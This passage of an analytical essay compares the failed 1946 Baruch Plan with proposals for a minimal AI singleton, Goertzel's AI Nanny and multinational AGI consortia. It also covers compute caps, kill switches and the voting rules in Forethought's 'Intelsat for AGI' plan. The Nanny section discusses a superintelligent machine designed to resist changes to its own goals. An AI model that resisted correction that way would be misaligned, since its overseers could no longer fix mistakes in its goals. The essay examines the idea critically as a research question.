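In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty, that its importance had been exaggerated in the discussion, and that the only real method of control was cooperation among the members of the United Nations. He also refused to weaken the veto "in any degree" on questions of peace and security. Baruch answered the argument about sovereignty in October. He said that every treaty reduces a state's freedom, but that states make treaties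 voluntarily and for their common advantage, and that the right to make them is part of sovereignty.

The Soviet position softened in 1947. Soviet negotiators accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, though they opposed stationing inspectors permanently in a country and offered almost nothing on hidden plants. They also proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, thought this phrase was worth exploring. It could have moved the argument from the Security Council's veto to the control body's voting rules, a much less sensitive political issue. Wu blames Baruch for refusing to bargain, but Baruch resigned after the December 1946 vote, before these concessions, so his successors share the responsibility.

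### An owner inside the national economy

Gromyko objected most strongly to international ownership. Commenting on the Commission's first report, he called ownership and management by an international body "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He said the body would interfere in the internal life of states and eventually act arbitrarily on matters entirely within their domestic jurisdiction.

He put the objection in economic terms on 5 March 1947, at a meeting listed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947). *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report from that week in Papers Past, summarises his argument that unlimited control of atomic energy by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's affairs. The Soviet Union, he said, could not let such an authority interfere with a state's economic life. He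 added that international management would logically end with countries dividing the profits according to their shares. He presumably expected the United States to hold the largest share. He also warned that a majority in the authority might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill.

If Gromyko was right, an authority limited to atomic energy would still have had power over the wider economy, because almost every industry uses electricity. If atomic power had become the main source of electricity for a Soviet industrial region, the Authority would have owned some of the reactors there and supplied the fuel for the rest. It might also have refused a growing region another reactor, whatever its needs, to preserve the strategic balance. The Authority would have had no legal power over steelworks or railways, but it could have held back both by withholding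 fuel or a new reactor. The Soviet government planned its whole economy, so it would have had to submit part of its plan to foreigners.

In its second report, of September 1947, the Commission's majority accepted that some of the Authority's activities might affect a nation's economy and that some would require compensation. It proposed that the Authority own materials and plants only as a trustee for all the member states. The treaty, rather than the Authority, would set out how to distribute plants and stockpiles among countries, and the Authority would need each host country's agreement on where to put them. The report also contained 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, some of which would require a warrant or special consent.

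These safeguards would have restricted what the Authority's officials could decide for themselves, but electricity would have remained just as important to the rest of the economy. In its third report, in 1948, the majority wrote that a new pattern of cooperation would have to replace traditional ideas of exploiting natural resources for private or national advantage. It limited this change to atomic energy but did not play down its size.

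Gromyko's fear was premature in one respect, because there was not yet any atomic power for the Authority to withhold. J. Robert Oppenheimer explained in a retrospective article, *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), that developing atomic power might take decades, and that no honest assessment could have presented it as immediate help for a world short of fuel. The Authority could hardly have held back the Soviet economy in its first ten years. But the charter was supposed to be permanent, and the Authority's power over national economies would have grown as the technology succeeded.

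This exposed a conflict within the plan. The productive work that Oppenheimer had thought essential to the Authority would also have given it power over its members' economies. An authority that only carried out inspections would have intruded less on industry, but the consultants had already rejected that option.

Gromyko had other reasons to keep foreign managers out. His government was building a bomb, although Wu thinks the negotiators may not have known how far the work had got. Foreign staff might also have discovered military and economic weaknesses in a country that had just survived a devastating invasion. Given these motives, it is hard to know how much the economic objection mattered to Moscow, but the objection could still be valid. Baruch's own team had resisted international ownership of mines for similar reasons.

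Some of the Americans hoped that the plan would also change the Soviet Union. Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a history of the negotiations before he became a US senator, judged that the consultants expected it to cause another revolution in Russian society (cited by Wu). Oppenheimer wrote that the prevailing view in America had been that atomic energy was an opportunity to cause "a decisive change in the whole trend of Soviet policy". Soviet leaders therefore had some reason to suspect that a body with a narrow legal remit would also change how their country was run.

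### Who would give up what first

The United States would have kept its bombs until late in the transition. Acheson's committee had insisted that the transition happen in stages, but the consultants disliked writing the stages into the report because doing so implied distrust of other nations. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on the committee, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the American atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people.

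Baruch said that once the Authority and its system of control were working, states would stop making bombs and destroy the ones they had, but he gave no date. When Soviet delegates asked for one, the Commission's majority answered that this should happen when the safeguards in operation would "clearly signify to the world" that every state was secure. The majority wanted the Commission to decide when each stage was complete, and ten of its twelve members usually voted with the United States.

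Soviet leaders could see that they would have to make their most important concessions early. Since the Authority was to start with raw materials, its geologists would have entered Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs. If the talks or the transition then broke down, the United States would keep its weapons and know more about Soviet uranium. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the US Navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which probably made the American promise to give them up less convincing. Truman wrote to Baruch that month that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

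The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. A Soviet amendment of 1947 called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The American delegate replied that the real danger was the nuclear material inside them, which both sides wanted to keep for peaceful use, so the important question was who would control it. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

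### The votes and the end of the talks

A committee of scientists reported in October 1946 that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. It did not consider whether states would accept such control. On 31 December the Commission approved its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report drew largely on the American proposals but dropped the requirement that the Authority own mines or ore in the ground.

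In February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council (1947) that the Commission's work had at least clarified individual states' positions. The Council could not agree on the Commission's first report and sent the matter back to it. The Commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments and approved its second report in September. Ten members again voted in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse.

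That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports, and Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the attitude of certain states had caused the difficulties. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The talks resumed at the Assembly's insistence and deteriorated quickly. The Assembly suspended them in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

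### Which objections concerned the remit

The dispute over who should disarm first would have arisen under any agreement to abolish a weapon that only one side possessed, whatever the Authority's remit. Soviet secrecy would also have been an obstacle to any treaty with serious inspection, and the veto would have been an obstacle to any treaty that relied on the Security Council to punish violations.

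The objection to foreign ownership of industry applied only to the kind of authority that the Americans proposed. A ban on atomic weapons, even one with inspectors, would not have put an international body in charge of a country's reactors. The consultants gave Moscow a new reason to refuse when they chose ownership over inspection alone.

Bush's worry about the Soviet armies applied to any agreement limited to atomic energy, which would have removed the main American military advantage and left the main Soviet one. Baruch's proposal for general disarmament would have addressed this imbalance but required both sides to give up far more. An agreement confined to one field can therefore be harder to accept when rivals are strong in different fields.

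A plan without international ownership might still have failed. The first report backed away from international ownership of mines, but this did not win Soviet support. The Soviet proposal included no international ownership, and the United States would not accept it. Limiting the authority to one technology did not cause the distrust between the two governments, but it also did not reduce what they had to give up by enough to overcome that distrust.

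### Doomed or mishandled?

Historians disagree about whether different choices could have saved the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The US and Soviet governments expected very different things from control, their interests conflicted around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the US administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented his plan. They describe some support for international control as "tenuous and cynical".

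Historians reportedly know much less about the Soviet side. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents documents from Stalin's personal files, but most concern only the last three months of 1946.

Wu puts more weight on American mistakes. The planners asked what an effective system would need and gave little thought to whether Moscow could accept it. Some officials expected the American monopoly to last up to 25 years, so they felt able to insist on their own terms. Washington had also consulted Britain and Canada before approaching the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, Secretary of War until September 1945, had suggested bringing the Soviet Union into atomic development as soon as possible after the war, but the administration did not follow his advice. Lieberman thought Moscow might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as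 a Soviet sphere of influence, though Wu notes that nobody can prove or disprove this.

According to a history of the bomb project by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or on the stages. This gives some support to the charge of American rigidity. Even so, Wu judges that the two countries' plans were irreconcilable in the circumstances of the time, and that a workable agreement would have required a profound change in ideas of sovereignty and security.

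The pessimists have the better case. American mistakes help explain why the talks went so badly, but correcting them would not have solved the hardest problem. Even with a compromise on the veto, Stalin would have had to stop a bomb programme that was about three years from success while his main rival still had bombs. More flexible American negotiators might have won Soviet agreement to a weaker system of periodic inspections, but the consultants had designed the Authority to replace that kind of system.

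Oppenheimer reached a similar verdict in January 1948. He thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also blamed the US government for leaving the matter to the United Nations instead of pursuing it early and directly with Soviet leaders. Still, he saw little evidence that acting sooner, more clearly or more generously would have worked.

He also criticised the "schizophrenic separation" between atomic policy and everything else. The United States had asked for trust and openness in atomic energy while its policies elsewhere assumed conflict with the Soviet Union. In May 1946 he had hoped that states would learn to share sovereignty in one field and then do the same in others. He now wrote that close collaboration on atomic energy had never seemed likely to succeed "unless coupled with a comparable cooperation in other fields". If he was right, an atomic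 agreement could not come first, because it depended on trust that the two governments also needed to build elsewhere.

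## What would Bostrom's minimal singleton do?

Nick Bostrom's minimal singleton would have irresistible force but use it for very few purposes. The Atomic Development Authority was also to have a narrow role, governing only atomic energy, but it would have had no force able to stop a great power from seizing its plants.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says the single decision-making agency at the top of a singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could also effectively control major features of its domain, "including taxation and territorial allocation". The Atomic Development Authority would have had neither power, so it would not have been a singleton, even though its rules would have bound every member state.

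### Why a singleton need not be a world government

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) that nobody could threaten or thwart.

Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no central institution. If every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count the values and the people who held them as a single agency. A moral code could have the same effect if its followers favoured one another, because outsiders would then gain by adopting it, and it might spread until it organised the whole world. A government of the entire Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

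All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party does what seems best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One state or group might take a decisive lead in technology, or support for a singleton might grow gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe. Trying to form one could be dangerous. Zweibelson (2023), who works for the US Space Command, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might end war or might set off a new one between those who had it and those still trying to build their own.

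### The minimal version

Bostrom has described a very restrained singleton at least twice. In the 2005 paper, it is a superintelligent machine that people would hardly ever detect in their daily lives, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that might guarantee security or carry out some other minimal tasks of government. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that a singleton could set very strict limits on its own use of power, for example by "punctiliously confining itself" to ensuring that everyone followed certain international rules set by treaty, or libertarian principles.

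Suppose a treaty banned only engineered plagues. A minimal singleton enforcing it would shut down a laboratory that was making one. It would ignore elections, taxes, ordinary crime and perhaps even a border war fought with rifles.

Bostrom offers this as one possibility among many and has not worked it out as a plan. In these passages, he does not explain who would write the list of tasks, how anyone would check that the singleton kept to it, or who could change it. The consultants of 1946 tried to answer such questions for mines and reactors.

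Bostrom does give one reason to think restraint is possible. He warns against assuming that every singleton would, like a large human bureaucracy, tend to micromanage and expand its own powers. Some would and others might not. Remit growth is therefore not inevitable, but this is no reason to expect any particular singleton to show restraint.

### Unlimited capacity, limited use

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to overcome every rival and control taxation and territory. The minimal version has these abilities but leaves most of them unused because its remit limits what it does. If it lost the ability to impose its will outside that remit, it would no longer be a singleton.

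The member states of the federal government with one power, described earlier, kept their own police, revenue and courts, so they had some means of resisting if it exceeded its remit. The limits on a singleton, by contrast, would all have to be internal. They could still be real, because Bostrom allows that its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals, and such a singleton could have a constitution and judges. Many national governments obey courts they could easily crush, partly because soldiers and officials might refuse an unlawful order. But a machine that carried out its own orders would not need their cooperation.

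People disagree about whether unused power is harmful in itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not they ever do. On this view, a slave with a kind master is not free. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test and five others to a superintelligent authority with a limited remit, and finds structural failures on four. Rost thinks that better institutions might fix two of these, including the difficulty of keeping the authority within its remit, but that people would still be unable to follow the authority's reasoning and would still be dominated because of its permanent superiority.

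If Pettit is right, a minimal singleton could stay perfectly within its limits and everyone would still be unfree. Someone who thinks only actual interference reduces freedom would answer that a singleton that never interferes with people has not reduced anyone's freedom. That answer depends on the restraint lasting. Rost expects constant pressure to widen the singleton's remit, because it would by assumption be better than any human institution at every task. If the restraint failed, nobody outside the singleton could correct it.

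### How large is the task of preventing catastrophe?

The obvious job for a minimal singleton is to prevent catastrophes and do nothing else. Bostrom lists four problems that a good singleton might solve, though he gives them as reasons for wanting some kind of singleton, not as the duties of a minimal one. They still show how much the word "catastrophe" might cover.

The first is arms races in very destructive weapons. This is closest to the work of the Atomic Development Authority, and a ban with inspections might be enough. Bostrom adds that arms races are expensive even when no war follows, but a singleton that stopped one only to save money would be going beyond preventing catastrophe.

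The next problem is a race to colonise space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists competing without a singleton would burn up the resources of space, which Bostrom calls "our cosmic commons". This could happen without anyone on Earth dying. To prevent it, a singleton would have to control who left, where they settled and how much they used, and it would have to enforce those limits everywhere they went.

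Bostrom's third problem is extreme inequality, in which a state, an elite group or one person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. To prevent this, a singleton would have to watch every laboratory that might pull far ahead, then hold the leading ones back or make them share their gains. It might well need its power to tax.

The last is evolution. Competition might favour traits that eventually produce a terrible world, even if no one wants it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could respond by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function for the population", which means changing which traits lead to the most descendants. It might have to regulate reproduction, or at least the rewards for it, and people would surely notice.

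Whether the last three problems belong in the remit depends on the definition of catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom sets the threshold at disasters at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which a wasteful space race would not reach. But he also mentions a standard that sounds stricter, existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's potential. He treats the 15 per cent threshold as the lower bar, and for sudden disasters it is, since a war could kill a fifth of humanity without ruining its long-term future. However, the existential standard also covers some slow losses that kill no one and so fall outside the 15 per cent threshold, such as wasting a galaxy's worth of resources.

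The singleton's remit would even include preventing too much caution. Bostrom says that completely stopping technological development would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. The singleton would therefore have to suppress dangerous inventions and also stop anyone from suppressing invention in general. Whoever interpreted the word "catastrophe" would in practice decide how much the singleton governed.

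### What prevention could require

Even a singleton that fits the narrower definition may have to do a great deal. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He describes four ways the world might be vulnerable to a black ball, which need different remedies.

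| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops virtually every attempt, in every country |
| Powerful states gain by acting destructively | A nuclear war that the first side to strike survives almost unharmed | Global governance able to disarm states |
| Very many people each do a little damage | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance able to make every state regulate its people |
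| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and study, with no guarantee |

A singleton would have no special advantage against the last danger. Bostrom defines this danger as a case in which everyone would go ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The first danger calls for the most intrusive response. Bostrom finds milder ones weak. Even if persuasion or better mental health care halved the number of people willing to destroy a city, he thinks the risk might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and over most of that range half as many such people could still devastate civilisation.

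Governments can also restrict materials, which works well when the materials are rare. The 1946 plan could concentrate on uranium and thorium because an atomic bomb requires one of them or something derived from them. An authority guarding against a bomb made from household goods would have no short list of materials to control, so it would have to watch people.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in every direction. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, tracking the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name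 as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

States could run these systems themselves, but if one release of a disease could kill billions, a single state without adequate controls would endanger everybody. Bostrom writes that a state which refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". Making it comply would require strong global governance. An authority with only one purpose would then overrule a country's constitution on how the police may treat its own citizens.

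Bostrom's remedy for dangerous states is more familiar. He suggests a ban on nuclear weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary, or a global institution that keeps its own nuclear arsenal in case a state tries to rearm. Oppenheimer rejected the second idea in 1946, partly because he feared that the host country would seize the bombs.

Bostrom limits what his argument supports. The policing needs to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the global institution needs to settle only disputes that could otherwise end in devastation. It need not be able to make states cooperate on many other matters. This is the closest he comes to defining the remit of a minimal singleton. He adds that, as far as this argument goes, the power need not be wholly legitimate, and a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

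### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, it could monitor the whole world continuously for less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not say how he measures output, and the claim depends on it. When the paper appeared in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the annual cost would have been:

7.7 billion × $140 ≈ $1.08 trillion

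World output in 2019 was roughly 88 trillion dollars at market exchange rates, which makes the cost about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, output was roughly 135 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom's statement was therefore true only at purchasing power parity. That measure suits the wages of locally hired officers, but market rates suit cameras and computer chips better, since countries buy them at world prices. Growth and inflation have since reduced 140 dollars a head to about 1 per cent of world output even at market rates.

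The choice of measure does not weaken the argument much. States already spend more than 2 per cent of world output on their armed forces, and Bostrom expects a working system to save money on policing, courts and prisons. A more serious weakness is that he assumes the future price of 140 dollars and does not break it down. If the figure is even roughly right, though, the expense would do little to deter a government that wanted such a system.

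If a blogger explained how to turn a newly published discovery into a weapon, the authorities might have only hours or days to react. They could not build a surveillance system that fast, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a forum summary of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), lists a similar aim called "conditional stabilization", which means being able to set up a singleton or intensive global surveillance if the need arises.

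This leaves the same gap between what the authority can do and what it does. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government starts using all of the capacity. He suggests designing the system so that it operates only with permission from several independent parties, and so that officials see only the information they need. These safeguards would make the unused capacity harder to abuse, which a promise of restraint cannot do. But they depend on the independence of the parties that give permission, and a singleton could by definition overcome anyone who threatened its supremacy.

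### Doubts about the vulnerable world

Bostrom warns readers not to take the paper as a recommendation. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global governance, because people already know them well, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment.

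Hanson objects to this division of labour. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that anyone who looks for new advantages of governance in the far future should also look for new disadvantages. He doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has never seen data showing such a trend. He cites Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who found no strong trend either. Sandberg noted that, by one index, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also repeats lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law. It may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against one that calls for less.

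The missing trend is good evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but weaker evidence about inventions that nobody has made yet. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But burning magnesium is hot enough to strip oxygen from carbon dioxide, and anyone who understood the chemistry could set the whole landscape alight. Statistics from before the discovery would show no trend. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows that such a danger could stay hidden without showing that Earth has one.

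Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even without stronger policing or governance. He regards the two as ends of a range. He is very reluctant to accept universal surveillance and suspects that there are other solutions, though he does not yet say which is best. He also asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are today. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done little harm with all they know about people. But those organisations answer to courts and have competitors or political superiors, so their record is a poor guide to how a singleton would behave.

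### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a machine version in more detail than Bostrom does. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) believes that nobody can halt technological progress and that it lets people do more and more damage with less and less skill. He thinks humanity needs time to prepare for a "Singularity", meaning runaway progress driven by machines much more intelligent than people. The Nanny would provide that time. It would be about as much more intelligent than humans as humans are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots.

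Its makers would program it with a fixed set of goals. It would have to:

- give up control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- prevent technologies that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals;
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of such things as food, water and housing;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
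- listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals.

It would also strongly resist changing these goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

Unlike Bostrom's minimal singleton, Goertzel's Nanny has a time limit, but its remit is much broader. An agency that ended scarcity would run much of the world's economy. Goertzel concedes that setting up the Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now.

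Goertzel responds to the fear that the Nanny would become a dictator by arguing that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address the risk that the goals were badly written in the first place, which he calls a tough problem without a perfect solution. Because the machine would resist changes to its goals, a mistake could last for two centuries. According to the forum wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interests. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is much easier to build, since it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. He is right that this removes one of the hardest problems,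 but the Nanny's makers would still have to specify its goals correctly before giving it control of the world.

The time limit is less secure than it looks. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's 2012 journal article, considers two designs, one that delays the Singularity and one that prevents it permanently. Even the temporary Nanny would have to let someone build a machine more intelligent than itself, while also following instructions to prevent technologies that could interfere with its work. It would have to decide for itself whether to allow a new machine or prevent it. If the handover took place, the new machine would control the world, and the goals Goertzel lists do not require that machine ever to give control back.

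## What would a multilateral AGI consortium control?

A consortium with the sole right to build AGI would mainly control training, the process in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, inside an AI model until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, but the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Most plans therefore set a compute threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4.

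The main plans differ on who may conduct large training runs. One reserves them for a single international laboratory. Another assigns them to a company working for a group of governments, which can also license other developers. A third bans them entirely.

### MAGIC, a single laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would bring leading AI researchers together in one highly secure facility, the only place in the world where training a model above the threshold would be legal. They give no figure for the threshold but expect to lower it as better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

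Supporters of a consortium want a monopoly because they think audits of finished models come too late. A model might become dangerous while its developers are still training it, so someone has to watch the training and be able to stop it. The consultants of 1946 wanted their monopoly mainly because governments distrusted each other.

The consortium would have no police of its own. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out most of the necessary chips, to refuse any training run above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that these companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. Governments would check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

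MAGIC would have much more direct power over its own researchers. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work on computers cut off from the internet, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere.

The facility would be in a neutral, secure place. But with only one laboratory, there could be no strategic balance between countries like the one planned for atomic plants in 1946, and the host country could seize everything at once. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, which would reduce this danger but make secrets harder to protect.

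All countries could join MAGIC. It would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems such as curing cancer, and give the results to every member. If its researchers later produced safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits from automating much of the economy. But membership would not give a country access to the research itself, because Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to observe the moratorium but only a few carefully chosen people to do the advanced work.

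The proposal leaves out political feasibility and most of the consortium's constitution, including a voting rule, a formula for dividing the profits and a court to settle disputes. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries could start by imposing national moratoriums on the companies they oversee, then turn these into a treaty.

### From a shared laboratory to a ban

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, soon recommended combining the consortium with a global cap on training and a duty on developers to show that their systems were safe enough (*Taking control*, 2023). A month later, he and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and cited MAGIC as a promising way to oversee a moratorium.

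In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, published *A Narrow Path*, a three-stage plan. Countries would first introduce laws and institutions intended to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international bodies strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Finally, once they had developed a science that could measure intelligence and predict its behaviour, they would work towards powerful AI under human control. The plan includes a joint research body called GUARD, but most of the early work is prohibition. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks citizens to lobby for national bans that could later support a treaty.

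Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, doesn't mention a consortium that builds anything. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", developing superintelligence, because no technical method for keeping humans in control is in sight. The countries in his agreement would prevent development at home and deter it abroad with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. A joint laboratory was central to his plan less than three years earlier. The new plan leaves it out, though he doesn't say he has given up the idea.

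### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Forethought worked out in detail how a consortium might build AGI. It modelled the proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The proposal's central idea is to let the United States make most decisions and give other countries real influence over a few important ones. The proposal is tentative, and Forethought does not currently plan to develop it further.

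The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but Forethought leaves it off the list of founders to improve the chance that China will join. Forethought assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could buy shares later, as could other governments and very large companies.

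The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. It would own the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This differs from MAGIC, where the consortium's own researchers would build the systems.

In Forethought's summary of the plan, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but its draft treaty is less strict. The treaty would in effect let the organisation license companies in member countries to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, provided they accepted oversight to verify that the models could not do much to automate AI research.

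Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which countries would hold in proportion to their shares. In the draft treaty, these decisions would need two-thirds:

- which company develops AGI, and whether any company may own and sell the results;
- limits on the AI's goals, for example a rule that it must not be loyal to one country or person;
- when to use a model or release its weights;
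- whether to turn away a willing new member, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcing the treaty and amending it.

### Who could pass or block a decision

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that observe the training limit and do not attack members. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. In Forethought's main proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of six of the nine founders.

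The results below assume that countries buy all the shares on sale, that every share carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent evenly.

| Who votes together | Share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Can pass and block | Can block |
| United States and the eight other founders | 67% | Can pass and block | Can pass and block |
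| Every country except the United States | 48% | No power | Can block |
| Four founders other than the United States | 7.5% | No power | Can block, by the founders' rule |
| One country that bought all the shares on sale | 23% | No power | No power |

The nine founders could therefore pass a major decision against the rest of the world, with a third of a percentage point to spare. If one of the smaller founders refused, the others would need votes from outside the group.

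However, companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American portion would be:

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

That is more than two-thirds, so the United States would have enough votes to pass major decisions alone, as it would at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. The founders' rule is the only voting rule that would prevent this, and Forethought's draft treaty omits it. To give the other founders the influence that Forethought intends, negotiators would have to restore the rule or cap the American share of the votes.

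The list of major decisions also omits changing the 10²⁷ limit and approving a training run outside the project. Other countries would help decide what the project did with its own AI, but unless lawyers counted these two decisions as enforcement, the United States could make both by itself. It could license an American company over every other member's objection.

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the project's data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founding government would have access to kill switches for the centres. The organisation would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, if technically possible, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. These safeguards might matter more than the votes, since a government willing to seize a data centre would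 probably not be deterred by losing a vote.

Non-members in good standing would receive part of the profits, paid access to the project's less restricted models, and the right to trade in products made with AI. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

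The profits would be thinly spread. Ten per cent of the shares would be reserved for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, Nigeria, with almost 3 per cent of the world's people, would have about 0.17 per cent of the shares. A country needs more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board. Even a small share might be worth a great deal if AGI transformed the economy, but Nigeria would have almost no say in how that happened.

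### A ban with no builder

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a body that would build nothing. They work at MIRI, and their draft treaty would postpone superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. It sets these limits:

- below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission;
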